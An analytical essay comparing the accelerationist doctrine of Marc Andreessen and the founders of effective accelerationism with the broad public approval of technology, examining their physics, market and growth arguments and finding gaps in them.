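# Accelerationist doctrine and mass technology optimism

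## The doctrine and the attitude being compared

Accelerationists and much of the general public agree that technology has made life better, but they draw very different conclusions from that belief. A small circle of founders, investors and writers holds an accelerationist doctrine, an explicit set of linked claims that people should speed up technological and economic progress and that attempts to slow it are wrong. Mass technology optimism is the broad approval of technology, with no theory attached, that pollsters regularly find among much of the general public.

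Holders of the doctrine infer a duty from the sentence, and a policy from the duty. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) lists starvation, darkness, cold and pandemics as problems that inventions solved. He then argues that slowing artificial intelligence (AI) will cause deaths, and that allowing deaths that faster AI would have prevented is "a form of murder". If he is right, governments should leave the development of technology to markets and remove whatever slows it.

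Someone who tells a pollster that technology has made life better commits to much less than an accelerationist does. She has judged the past, on balance, perhaps with antibiotics or her washing machine in mind. Her answer leaves open how fast the next invention should arrive and who should check it first. Most people who approve of technology also want the government to regulate it, and the two views are consistent. To get from her answer to Andreessen's duty to accelerate technology, she would also have to believe that speed produced the gains, that restraint only ever reduced them, and that the next technology will resemble the last. Someone who thinks safety rules are a large part of why flying is worthwhile can agree that technology has made life better and reject all three of these claims.

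### Attitude, belief system and constraint

The pollster records an attitude. In 1993, Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken defined an attitude as a psychological tendency to evaluate a particular thing with "some degree of favor or disfavor", which Albarracin (2021) calls perhaps the most conventional definition in use. The thing can be as narrow as one brand of phone or as broad as technology in general. An attitude is a single judgment, and holding it does not determine a person's views on other subjects.

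The doctrine has many parts, which its holders think belong together. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) used the term "belief system" for a configuration of ideas and attitudes whose elements are "bound together by some form of constraint or functional interdependence". He avoided the word "ideology" because he thought writers had muddled it beyond use.

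Constraint, at any one moment, is how well an observer could predict a person's other views from one known view. Converse's example was Social Security, the American public pension. If a man opposes expanding it, he is probably a conservative, and he probably also opposes nationalizing industries, federal aid to schools and steeply progressive income taxes. Constraint comes in degrees, and researchers can measure it with an ordinary correlation. Suppose a survey asks whether technology does more good than harm and whether the government should test AI systems before companies sell them. If 70% of the people who like technology want testing, and so do 70% of the people who dislike it, knowing the first answer doesn't help predict the second, and constraint between the two is zero. If the figures were 10% and 90%, constraint would be very strong.

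Over time, constraint also means the probability that a change of mind on one point will force a change on another. If Andreessen came to believe that a slower rollout of AI would save lives, he would have to drop his charge that slowing AI is murder and rebuild much of his case against regulators. A retired teacher who generally thinks well of technology can learn that a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice and think worse of the chatbot without changing any other opinion.

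Converse called one belief more central than another if it survives unchanged when the two conflict. He also noticed that a few "crowning postures" often hold many narrower opinions together, and gave the example of social Darwinism, with its premise about the survival of the fittest. The example is apt because the founders of the online movement effective accelerationism (e/acc) later based their own system on thermodynamics and natural selection.

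A doctrine is a belief system that somebody has written down along with the reasons that connect its parts. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, draws nearly the same line between attitude and doctrine but uses different terms. It treats techno-optimism as the broad category and reserves "doctrine" for the belief that technology is inherently superior to every other way of solving problems.

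The reasons in a doctrine feel logical to the people who hold it, but Converse doubted that logic is the main reason its beliefs go together. One of his examples involves technology. The Shakers, an American religious sect, lived apart, dressed plainly, practiced celibacy and held their property in common. They also prized labor-saving inventions, put a good deal of collective effort into them, and built a prototype of the washing machine. A visitor who knew the Amish would have expected them to shun machines. Enthusiasm for technology can evidently accompany almost any set of beliefs.

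Converse argued that a tiny fraction of any population shapes many ideas into packages that appear logical. Other people receive each package whole, so that believing one thing means believing the next. People learn fairly easily which beliefs go together, but far fewer learn why. The constraint among beliefs therefore weakens with distance from the people who created the package, a decline Converse traced in American surveys of the 1950s. He warned observers not to assume that the connections seen among leaders' beliefs also exist among the people who seem to agree with them.

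### Who counts as the elite

Converse's elite consisted of politically active and well-informed people. The elite in this comparison is narrower and consists of the people who write accelerationist doctrine and those who publicly endorse or fund it. It includes Andreessen and the two pseudonymous founders of e/acc, Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, who had worked in physics. Ben Horowitz, who runs the firm Andreessen Horowitz with Andreessen, discussed the manifesto at length in the episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), which the firm posted again on January 1, 2026. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names a few other technology figures who took up the e/acc label: Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator; the software founders Chris Prucha and Ciaran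 Lee; and the science investor Jim O'Neill.

That list is short, and being rich or building AI does not put anyone on it. Most founders, investors and AI researchers have signed no manifesto. Andreessen uses "we" throughout his text, but he is its only author, and his firm states on its website that such posts express the individual's views, not the firm's.

Many prominent insiders have publicly endorsed the opposite view. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause development of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than a thousand people initially signed, including AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque. That May, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a Center for AI Safety statement warning of a risk of extinction from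 AI. The New Atlantis reports a suspicion that the large laboratories were partly courting regulators, so the signatures are weak evidence of private belief, though still good evidence that the industry has no common doctrine. The e/acc founders were themselves reacting to colleagues they found timid.

Donations are even weaker evidence of belief in the doctrine than signatures. A donor may pay to defeat a regulation without holding any theory about growth or the universe, so backers of a political committee count as backers of the doctrine only if they have also endorsed the doctrine's claims.

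### From Land's accelerationism to a political network

Accelerationism was originally much darker than a theory of how life gets better. Its best-known source is Nick Land, an English philosopher who worked in the 1990s with the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick University. According to an essay in e-flux, he drew on cybernetics, the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, complexity science, British rave music and cyberpunk novels. In *Meltdown*, Land pictured the Earth in the grip of a "technocapital singularity" in which markets "learn to manufacture intelligence" and social order crumbles. D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* dates one line from that text, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", to 1994.

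The mechanism behind the imagery is a feedback loop in which, in Land's view, commerce and industry stimulate each other and the process runs away. A thermostat does the reverse, using negative feedback to correct every departure from a set temperature. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, a short retrospective from 2017, traces the idea to a passage in Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), which proposed to "accelerate the process" of the market instead of withdrawing from it. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the term "accelerationism" some four decades after *Anti-Oedipus*, as a criticism. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to build a left-wing version that would keep technological acceleration and drop capitalism. Land thought the two inseparable and dismissed the project.

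In Land's account, the process "grows in order to grow", and mankind is its "temporary host, not its master". Nothing in this implies that technology has made life better or will do so, or that anyone has a duty to advance it. The optimistic half of the present doctrine has other sources, including what Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron called the Californian Ideology in 1996, a mixture of free-market politics and faith in technology as a means to personal freedom.

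The two strands came together online. Verdon announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022, in a post he later admitted was partly a joke. On July 10, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) gave it a theory that grounded acceleration in physics and evolution and credited Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The movement had grown out of late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. Its members bonded there over a dislike of AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI, and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. The name "effective accelerationism" is itself a jab at effective altruism. "We started ripping on EAs and AI safety," Verdon recalled in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with Andreessen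 that March.

Andreessen published his manifesto on October 16, 2023. He listed Land and both e/acc founders among more than fifty "patron saints", and he took from Land the term techno-capital, which treats markets and technology as one self-reinforcing process of growth. But he rejected Land's conclusion that humanity is a temporary host for this process, writing "It serves us" of the same machine.

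Readers often conflate the two texts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a critical paper, summarizes e/acc as the belief that everything good comes from growth, that free markets organize a technological society best, that human wants are infinite, and that intelligence and energy should drive each other upward without limit. Those are Andreessen's propositions almost word for word, whereas the founding *Notes* are based on free energy and natural selection. This is understandable because each side cites or promotes the other, but a person can accept Andreessen's economics without accepting the physics in the *Notes*.

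In August 2025 part of this elite moved into electoral politics. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped to launch Leading the Future, a $100 million network built around super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates (Bloomberg Law, *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push*, August 25, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had earlier supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill after opposition from both parties (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, 2025). By January 2026 the network had raised $50.8 million, about half of it from Andreessen and Horowitz, who had each given $12.5 million (Bloomberg Government, *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel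 AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul*, 2026).

The network made a milder public case than the manifesto and did not ask voters to endorse a theory of markets as minds. Its founders spoke of innovation, competition with China and bringing AI's benefits into the world. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes its central demand as federal rather than state regulation.

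### The four claims and the puzzle they raise

Four claims make up the doctrine that the founders of e/acc and Andreessen have set out between them:

- Speeding up technology is a moral duty, because delay costs lives.
- Growth is the source of everything good, and technology is its only lasting source.
- Markets are a form of intelligence, and no planner or regulator can match them.
- Talk of risk, including existential risk (the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses its prospects), demoralizes society and gets in the way.

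Accelerationists differ in how strongly they make the last claim. Andreessen lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and even "risk management" among the names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign". The founders of e/acc have said repeatedly that they support work on making AI reliable and aligned with human welfare, but object to being guided by fear. Both Andreessen and the e/acc founders still oppose the restrictions that worried people ask for.

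Caution here means support for rules, testing or a slower pace for a technology, whether or not one likes the technology. A person who accepts all four claims has very little room for caution, but most members of the public who accept only the opening sentence are cautious. Why is approval of technology compatible with caution for these members of the public but not for people who accept all four claims?

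Converse's work suggests that people may like technology and still support regulating it because nobody has told them that the two are supposed to conflict. If that is the whole explanation, people who learn the doctrine and the reasons for it should become less cautious. But people may like technology partly because somebody checks it, in which case they could understand Andreessen's argument and still want the checks. It is also possible that only the elite's combination of optimism and opposition to regulation needs a special explanation, since Andreessen and Horowitz invest in the companies that AI rules would bind.

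## Effective accelerationism and the idea of capitalism as intelligence

Most of the accelerationist case against regulators depends on the claim that markets are a form of intelligence. Anyone who believes this will see a safety rule as a slow intelligence interfering with a much better one. Andreessen defends the claim by comparing free markets with planners. In July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord had already made a more ambitious argument for it, deriving it from physics in a list of bullet points they described as "quickly put together".

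### The argument, step by step

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can still do work, like the energy in sunlight or sugar) and turns it into entropy, roughly disorder. Life began this way, and the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter gets better at it.
2. Many copies of an energy-capturing thing capture more than one copy does, so living things replicate. Evolution is a special case of the same principle.
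3. Intelligence is a faster version of this adaptation. It lets a living thing spot patterns that help it to get resources. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale.
4. Groups of intelligent agents, such as firms and states, form "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Under capitalism, resources typically go to the ones that are useful to civilization as a whole.
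5. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence, because it keeps reshaping civilization to find and use whatever is valuable around it.
6. Adaptation needs variance, meaning differences among the things that compete, and markets preserve more of it than planners do.
7. Regulators suppress variance to make society easier to control, so in the long run they hold civilization back.
8. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up, toward a limit that the founders call the technocapital singularity.

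This chain of reasoning draws scientific support from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how matter organizes itself, which he calls dissipative adaptation, and the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem about natural selection. The founders of effective accelerationism added the other steps themselves.

### What the physics covers

Imagine filming a molecule in warm water while some outside force pushes on it, then playing the film backward. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks derived exactly how much likelier the forward film is than the backward one:

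probability of forward film / probability of backward film = exp(Q / kT)

Q is the heat that the molecule releases into the water, T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If the molecule releases no heat, the two films are equally likely. If Q is ten times kT, the forward film is about 22,000 times more likely, so a change that releases a lot of heat hardly ever reverses.

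Crooks compared a process with its reversal, but England (2015), in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, wanted to compare different outcomes. If a ball sits in a valley that is being shaken, the shaking occasionally gives it enough energy to get over a hill into the next valley. If the ball then loses that energy as heat, it can't easily get back. England proposed that particles under a steady push accumulate such one-way changes, mostly at moments when they are good at absorbing energy from that push. After a while, the particles look as if someone had designed them for that push.

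England's mathematical claims are more cautious than this picture. He showed that the relative probability of two arrangements a system could reach from the same start depends on how much energy each one stores, how easily the system can reach it, and how much work the system absorbs on the way. Only the last factor concerns capturing energy. To isolate it, he compared arrangements that store equal energy and assumed that a vast number of them are equally easy to reach, which he called "a speculative hypothesis that must be tested empirically in particular systems". In one encouraging case, forty conducting beads in oil, under a strong voltage, tended to settle into branching shapes that dissipated energy faster. In another, silver nanoparticles that clumped together under a laser ended up with an optical response shifted toward the laser's wavelength, which he thought gave tentative support.

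Beff Jezos and bayeslord turned this into a law about the future of the universe, but England's own caveats rule that out. He warned against assuming that dissipation always increases, since the most likely result of pushing a system hard is sometimes "a pile of broken shards". Close to equilibrium, the tendency reverses, and a system settles where it produces the least entropy.

The step from there to evolution also has a gap. England's work on self-copying systems puts a minimum on the heat that something must give off to copy itself, but this doesn't show that whichever replicator gives off the most heat will outcompete the others. Nautilus (2016) reported that England avoids the word "consciousness" because he finds it too loaded, but the founders introduce it by their sixth bullet point.

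In December 2023 Verdon, who calls himself a proponent of England's theory, told the podcast host Lex Fridman that, according to the laws of physics, the future will be "better and grander statistically" (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), though England's equations include no measure of what is better.

### In what sense a market is intelligent

The founders define intelligence loosely, as the ability to spot patterns that help to acquire resources. Markets and ant colonies both qualify under that definition. Verdon still holds the strong version of the idea that capitalism is intelligence. In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he called capitalism "literally equivalent to an artificial intelligence algorithm". He explained that firms adapt to new opportunities because badly run firms fail, whereas governments face much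 less of this pressure.

Even if he is right, people have reason to defer to an intelligence only if it is working toward something they want. A superb chess program, for example, is no guide to raising children. The founders address this by asserting that resources go to organizations with "utility" to civilization, but a firm gets its resources from people who can pay. Verdon has more or less embraced this, and Fortune (2023) quoted him defending billionaires on the ground that their wealth is "kind of proof-of-stake voting". In a proof-of-stake blockchain, people who put up more coins get more say over which transactions count. If markets work like that, a rich person's wishes count far more than a poor person's, which hardly count at all. One can think this acceptable given what markets achieve, but that position needs an argument beyond calling the market intelligent.

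### Variance and Fisher's theorem

Fisher's theorem, as the founders state it, says that the average fitness of a population, meaning the number of descendants, changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose half the microbes in a dish leave one descendant each, the other half leave three, and descendants are exactly like their parents. The average fitness is 2. In the next generation, three quarters of the microbes belong to the faster type, so the average rises to 2.5. If the halves leave zero and four descendants, the variance is four times as large, and the average rises by 2 instead of 0.5. If every microbe leaves two descendants, the variance is zero and the average stays at 2.

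This is a sound reason to value experiment, and Verdon relies on it heavily. A market, he told Hsu, has "many walkers in the landscape of ideas", and some of them find branches of technology that no committee would have tried. In a footnote, the founders extend the idea to government, imagining "network states", communities with different systems of rule that compete for members and capital.

However, the theorem covers only inherited differences in a fixed environment, while the founders apply it to a world in constant change. Selection also uses up variance. In the dish where half the microbes leave no descendants, one round of competition leaves a single type and no variance. Something similar could happen with AI. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, pointed out on the podcast 80,000 Hours that if AI capabilities grow faster than exponentially, a small lead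 widens. In the extreme case, whoever makes a breakthrough first finds all the other improvements before anyone else and takes over. Anyone who values variance for its own sake may therefore need rules that stop the winner from eliminating the competition.

Half the microbes in that dish died. A population can absorb such losses, but a single civilization with no copies elsewhere can't. Hsu raised this with Verdon on behalf of people who worry about AI, saying they would gladly accept as much variance as possible if the risk of it going very badly for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that this trade is impossible because disruptive inventions come from the same extremes of the distribution as disasters. Suppressing the extremes, he argued, freezes the present system, which then breaks when the world changes.

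He has a point when nobody can tell in advance which experiments are dangerous, but often people can. Drug regulators stop a trial when patients start dying, without stopping the trials that are curing people. A rule that removes some of the bad outcomes lowers the variance and raises the average. This is consistent with Fisher's theorem, which describes the effect of selection on differences and doesn't specify where they should all come from.

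### From what is likely to what is right

The founders rely on the word "favors" to get from physics to duty. When a physicist says that a process favors an outcome, they mean that the outcome is likely. Iron is likely to rust, but nobody concludes that people should help it rust. One reader who commented on the post by Beff Jezos and bayeslord imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil.

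If the founders reply that a living woman contributes more to civilization than a dead one, then her life matters only for what she contributes, and the doctor is free to let her die once she retires.

A duty to help bring about the inevitable is also odd. Acceleration doesn't need a movement if physics guarantees it, and if regulators can stop it, then physics also permits a stalled civilization. Verdon told Hsu both that nobody has the power to stop progress and that without e/acc's resistance there would have been "pretty bad outcomes". These statements are consistent if he means that progress is inevitable in the long run but people can make the journey much worse. That view is reasonable, but it makes the suffering along the way his reason for acting, rather than thermodynamics.

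Suffering is a problem for his view because he denies that it is an objective quantity. He regards pleasure and pain as noisy signals of how likely an organism is to survive, and thinks that people who maximize pleasure end up with slot machines and drugs. He would rather maximize the free energy that civilization captures, which physicists can measure. This is a somewhat persuasive argument against crude hedonism, but pain can matter for other reasons even if it originated as a danger signal. A dying patient's pain is bad for her even though it no longer warns of anything useful. Free energy also isn't a good goal just because it is easy to measure, since people can measure a room's temperature precisely without wanting it as high as possible.

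Verdon's most frequent argument is more practical: "accelerate or die". Groups that adopt new technology displace groups that don't, so anyone who wants their family, company or country to last should adopt it too. This is often good advice for people who already want to last, but it doesn't show that everyone racing is better than everyone slowing down together. Countries in an arms race may each have good reason to arm and still all prefer a treaty. Hsu and Verdon agreed that a global limit on AI would take a powerful central authority, and Verdon expects self-interested people to capture any such authority. This is a serious objection, but it is political and doesn't depend on claims about free energy.

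The founders also say there is no need to worry about creating "zombie" intelligences, which behave intelligently but have no experiences, because conscious intelligences would outcompete them. But natural selection acts on what things do, so it wouldn't favor a conscious machine over a zombie that did all the same things with the same energy. The founders would need to show that experience itself improves performance, and they only assert it. They might appeal to their claim that consciousness emerges automatically with enough intelligence, but then there would be no zombies to outcompete. Bacteria have also thrived for billions of years, presumably without experiencing anything, which suggests that evolutionary success doesn't require consciousness.

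Whether machines can be conscious matters here because the founders of effective accelerationism don't mind if machines replace humans. If they are wrong about zombies, meaning beings that act intelligently without being conscious, a civilization could capture the energy of whole galaxies and have no conscious beings to enjoy it.

### Hayek's version, without the physics

The best argument for step 5 is much older than e/acc and doesn't rely on claims about organisms or entropy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that one authority struggles to plan an economy because the necessary knowledge is never in one place. Much of it is what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" rather than scientific knowledge. Examples include which machine is standing idle and which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics can't convey such facts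 to a planner, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in the ways that matter.

Hayek used the example of tin to show how prices get around the problem. If a source of supply disappears or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises, and buyers use less or switch to a substitute. The substitute's price then rises too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy. Tens of thousands of people economize on tin without an order from anyone, and hardly any of them know why the price rose, or need to. Hayek thought it "more than a metaphor" to describe prices as a system of telecommunications.

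In this version the intelligence stays in the people, and prices connect them. Hayek was also careful not to claim too much. He wrote that people stumbled on the price system without understanding it and are still "very far from having learned to make the best use of it". He complained that critics misrepresented his side as believing that the ideal system had arisen by a miracle.

Step 7 of the argument is strongest as a case against requiring officials to approve each use of AI in advance. Officials don't know, as a bookkeeper does, which of her tasks a language model could safely take over, so they would forbid many good uses. Beff Jezos and bayeslord add that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that corrupting the few people at the top corrupts everything below them.

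Hayek helps the accelerationists less on other questions. He granted that a well-chosen body of experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is largely a scientific question, so expert testers can investigate it. Hayek was also arguing against a plan that directs the whole economy, whereas a rule against dumping solvent in rivers leaves the factory owner to decide everything else. A person can therefore accept all of Hayek's argument and still support safety rules, which is harder for someone who thinks every restriction slows down a cosmic process.

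The usual reply to the market argument is that prices leave out some costs. Suppose that smelting tin poisons a river and nobody downstream can make the smelter pay. The tin stays cheap, so people use more of it. Economists call such a cost an externality. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a critique of both e/acc and effective altruism, lists climate change among the externalities of unrestrained growth, and online radicalization and surveillance among the harms of building first and fixing later. Buterin (2023), who likes technology, argues in *My techno-optimism* that the world develops some kinds of technology too much and others too little, and that the formula "maximize profit" won't correct this by itself.

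Irreversible harms make the problem worse. Markets correct mistakes after they happen. A bad restaurant loses business and closes, and its customers eat somewhere else. This works as long as people survive the mistakes and can learn from them. Prices can sometimes reflect the risk of a disaster in advance, as insurance premiums do, but nobody can sell useful insurance against the end of civilization, because no one would be left to pay out or collect.

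In the interview with Hsu, Verdon answers that the remedy is more capable technology. If someone uses AI to attack computer networks or to design a disease, the best defense is better AI, held by many people and used to protect the systems under attack. He argues that a civilization that stops advancing also runs irreversible risks, such as being hit by an asteroid it lacks the technology to deflect. A central authority strong enough to halt AI could itself become a tyranny that nobody can remove.

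The last point deserves the most weight, because people who want strong controls have to explain who will oversee those enforcing them. The argument from better defenses is weaker. It assumes that defenders keep up with attackers, and Verdon himself describes the contest as a "cat and mouse game". The problem with prices also recurs, because protection against a shared disaster benefits people who haven't paid for it, so companies will supply too little. Governments fund flood barriers for the same reason. The asteroid is a reason to keep making progress over the coming centuries, but it has little bearing on whether a laboratory should spend another three months testing a model.

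### What e/acc took from Nick Land

The founders of effective accelerationism adopted Land's ideas of capitalism as intelligence and a technocapital singularity, along with an impatience with the assumption that humans are the ultimate purpose. Verdon still calls himself "Landian" on capitalism.

The founders of e/acc left out Land's refusal to approve of capitalist acceleration. They are emphatically for it and ask their readers to have "faith" in it. For Land, accelerationism is just capitalism becoming aware of itself. He answered "Totally" when the philosopher Vincent Lê remarked, in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, that asking whether he was "for" the process missed the point.

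According to Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), Lê wrote in the magazine Aeon in June 2026 that Land set out to puncture human narcissism, and that Land's ideas "radically diverge from the reigning conceptions of accelerationism today". Xenogothic, a left-wing blogger who still identifies with the older movement, objects in *Effective Accelerationism* that e/acc has dropped the revolutionary aim and no longer distinguishes progress from capitalist development. The post quotes Garry Tan, who had protested that e/acc is nonpartisan and wants "as much human abundance as possible". Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, notes that very few accelerationists remain if the word has its older meaning of embracing technology in order to break through to a postcapitalist future.

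Investors are still interested in Land. In October 2025 the firm Andreessen Horowitz posted a podcast episode, *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), with a segment on him that billed him as "Silicon Valley's favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher". The Dark Enlightenment is Land's name for a later, openly anti-democratic line of thought.

### Indifference to biology

Most people who like technology would support Tan's "human abundance". The *Notes* promise something else, declaring that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", the physical material that intelligence runs on. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and the *Notes* argue that intelligence will have to move into something other than flesh to reach it. They predict that people will come to see attachment to the human form much as they now see the belief that the sun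 goes around the earth. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes Beff Jezos describing the movement as building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us".

Hsu asked Verdon in 2026 what he would say to someone who doesn't care how splendid the successors are if humans disappear. Verdon replied that he understood the feeling, since genes that lacked it would have died out, but that people should try to step outside the game and see it as a whole. He said humans could stay as they are and slowly die out, change their genes with the help of AI, merge with machines, or share the universe with machines that have no tie to them. He expects all of these to happen and says he is at peace with it. He would prefer a partnership, and he thinks biology has a lot left to offer, since a brilliant human brain runs on about 20 watts. He also wants to ask how human culture can align itself with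 the persistence of machines, as well as the other way around.

Few ordinary optimists seem likely to follow him there. They are grateful for antibiotics because antibiotics keep people alive. They haven't endorsed a process that might carry on just as well without people, and neither has Andreessen, who insists that the machine serves us. Tan uses the same label as Verdon but seems to want something closer to what ordinary optimists want, so you can't tell much from the label about which of these futures a person hopes for.

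### Verdon's position in 2026

Verdon now describes the early e/acc persona as partly tactical. He told Hsu that social media rewarded extremes, so he deliberately took the position furthest from the worried consensus in the San Francisco Bay Area to counter it, whatever his own view. He thinks this worked, at least for now, and helped prevent too much regulation of AI. He is preparing more careful papers with researchers from the circle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory holds that living things act to avoid surprises. In April 2026 Andreessen's firm, a16z, posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), in which Verdon and Buterin debated whether anyone can or should steer AI.

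He has also become more suspicious of fear itself. He argues that people steer toward what they picture, so researchers who obsess over AI catastrophe make one more likely, and he cites the danger that people who study terrible viruses might let one escape. Some fears do fulfill themselves, as in bank runs, but fear can also prevent harm, as when engineers who worried about metal fatigue made aircraft safer. His virus example supports better laboratory security, which is a form of caution.

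His views on government have shifted the most. He used to favor pure decentralization and now thinks that some balance is right. He reasons that very little information about society reaches the top, so the government should exert only a little control, through simple and general rules. His model is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which makes one broad choice and leaves the rest to companies. He allows that AI might need some regulation, but he thinks that every current proposal has the wrong scope and that it is best to have no regulation until people understand how the technology works. He didn't say what a rule of the right scope would look like. A single requirement to test the most powerful models for a few dangerous abilities before release seems to be a candidate, since it takes very little information to state and leaves everything else to the companies.

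## Growth as the main good and speed as a duty in Andreessen's manifesto

Verdon derives the duty to accelerate from physics, while Andreessen derives much the same duty from economics. Most of Andreessen's premises would fit in an introductory economics course, so he can persuade people who find the thermodynamic god ridiculous. In an interview soon after the manifesto came out, published by Pethokoukis as *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Andreessen said that these views were "totally conventional and normie" thirty years ago and that Democrats of the Clinton years would have been fine with them.

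### From growth to a duty

According to Andreessen, societies, like sharks, "grow or die". Without growth, he argues, one person can gain only what another loses, so people stop building and fight over shares. He lists three sources of growth: more people, greater use of natural resources and better technology. He says that populations in rich countries are shrinking and that the use of resources runs into physical and political limits, so only technology can sustain growth forever. He suspects that technology also caused the other two, since it made larger populations and the use of resources possible.

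Technology raises living standards by raising productivity, the amount people can make from given inputs. Suppose a new oven lets a baker make 200 loaves in the time she used to take to make 100. Each loaf now costs her less. Other bakers buy the same oven and undercut her, so the price of bread falls. People who buy bread then have money left over, which Andreessen counts as a raise, and they spend it on other things that somebody has to make. He thinks human wants are infinite, so he expects this cycle of invention, falling prices and new demand to run forever and keep creating jobs. He calls it the techno-capital machine. It also pays for welfare programs, basic research and national defense, which is part of why he believes that "everything good is downstream of growth".

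Andreessen presents AI as the fastest way to get more technology because he sees it as a "universal problem solver" that speeds up everything else. He defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and counts advancing technology among the most virtuous things a person can do. He ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who wrote that people have "a duty to be optimistic" because the future is open and everyone is responsible for it.

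This duty makes more sense than Verdon's, because the future it obliges people to work for might not happen. But Deutsch's duty is to fight for a better world, which is a reason for speed only where speed makes the world better, so Andreessen has to show that it nearly always does.

### The deaths nobody sees

Pethokoukis asked Andreessen to defend his line that preventable deaths from slowed AI are "a form of murder". Andreessen answered with an idea from the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who told readers to count a policy's unseen effects as well as its seen ones. Newspapers name the victims when a regulator approves a dangerous drug, but nobody can identify the people who die because she delays a good drug by two years. Andreessen considers those unseen deaths "every bit as severe and important" as shootings.

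Andreessen is right that a death matters just as much when nobody can trace it to a decision. Regulators have an incentive to forget this, because the public blames them for drugs that kill people and rarely for drugs that arrive late. But murder requires an intent to kill, and a committee that spends six more months checking a drug intends to save lives and may succeed. Bastiat's rule also applies to the people a hasty release would kill, since nobody can identify them when a delay protects them. Regulators who count unseen deaths therefore have to compare the deaths a delay would cause with those it would prevent.

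Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. He says millions of people die every year because they burn wood or other biomass in their homes, and he blames regulators and activists for holding back modern energy. Indoor smoke does kill many people, and American regulators probably did make nuclear plants far too hard to build. But families usually cook over wood fires because their villages have no electrical grid and no money to build one, and American licensing rules are at most a distant cause of that.

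### The Nordhaus estimate

Andreessen argues that markets spread the gains from technology. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates. The other 98% goes to society, so Andreessen calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

He reports the number correctly. AIER, a free-market think tank, cites Nordhaus's 2004 study of the American economy outside farming between 1948 and 2001, which found that producers kept an average of 2.2% of the benefits of their advances. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, a revised version with estimates for major industries, again concluded that producers captured only a tiny fraction. The title presumably refers to the idea that an alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would be rich only until other people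 learned the trick and gold became as cheap as lead.

The estimate is good evidence against the idea that inventors mostly enrich themselves at everyone else's expense, but it doesn't support everything Andreessen builds on it. "Philanthropic" is the wrong word, because the baker with the new oven cuts her price only when other bakers force her to. A company that can shut out rivals may keep much more than 2%. An average from the postwar economy is therefore a poor guide to AI if a few firms end up controlling the best systems. Andreessen hates cartels and would agree that competition matters, but he offers the ratio as a general fact about technology in markets.

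Nordhaus also measured how producers and consumers divide the benefits of an invention. He didn't measure which consumers get the benefits or what happens to people who lose their jobs because of the invention. He also didn't subtract externalities such as climate change, which AIER notes is the subject he is better known for.

The low figure weakens the case for leaving technology to markets. An inventor who expects to keep 2% of a vaccine's value has a weak incentive to develop it, so economists often use findings like this to argue for public research funding. Andreessen is happy for taxes to pay for basic research, but he presents this as something a rich society can afford. Nordhaus's figure suggests that markets alone would supply too little of that research.

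### The enemies

Andreessen writes under the heading "The Enemy" that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". Besides existential risk and tech ethics, he lists sustainability, social responsibility, "trust and safety" (the work of removing fraud and abuse from online platforms) and the precautionary principle. He thinks many of these ideas come from communism.

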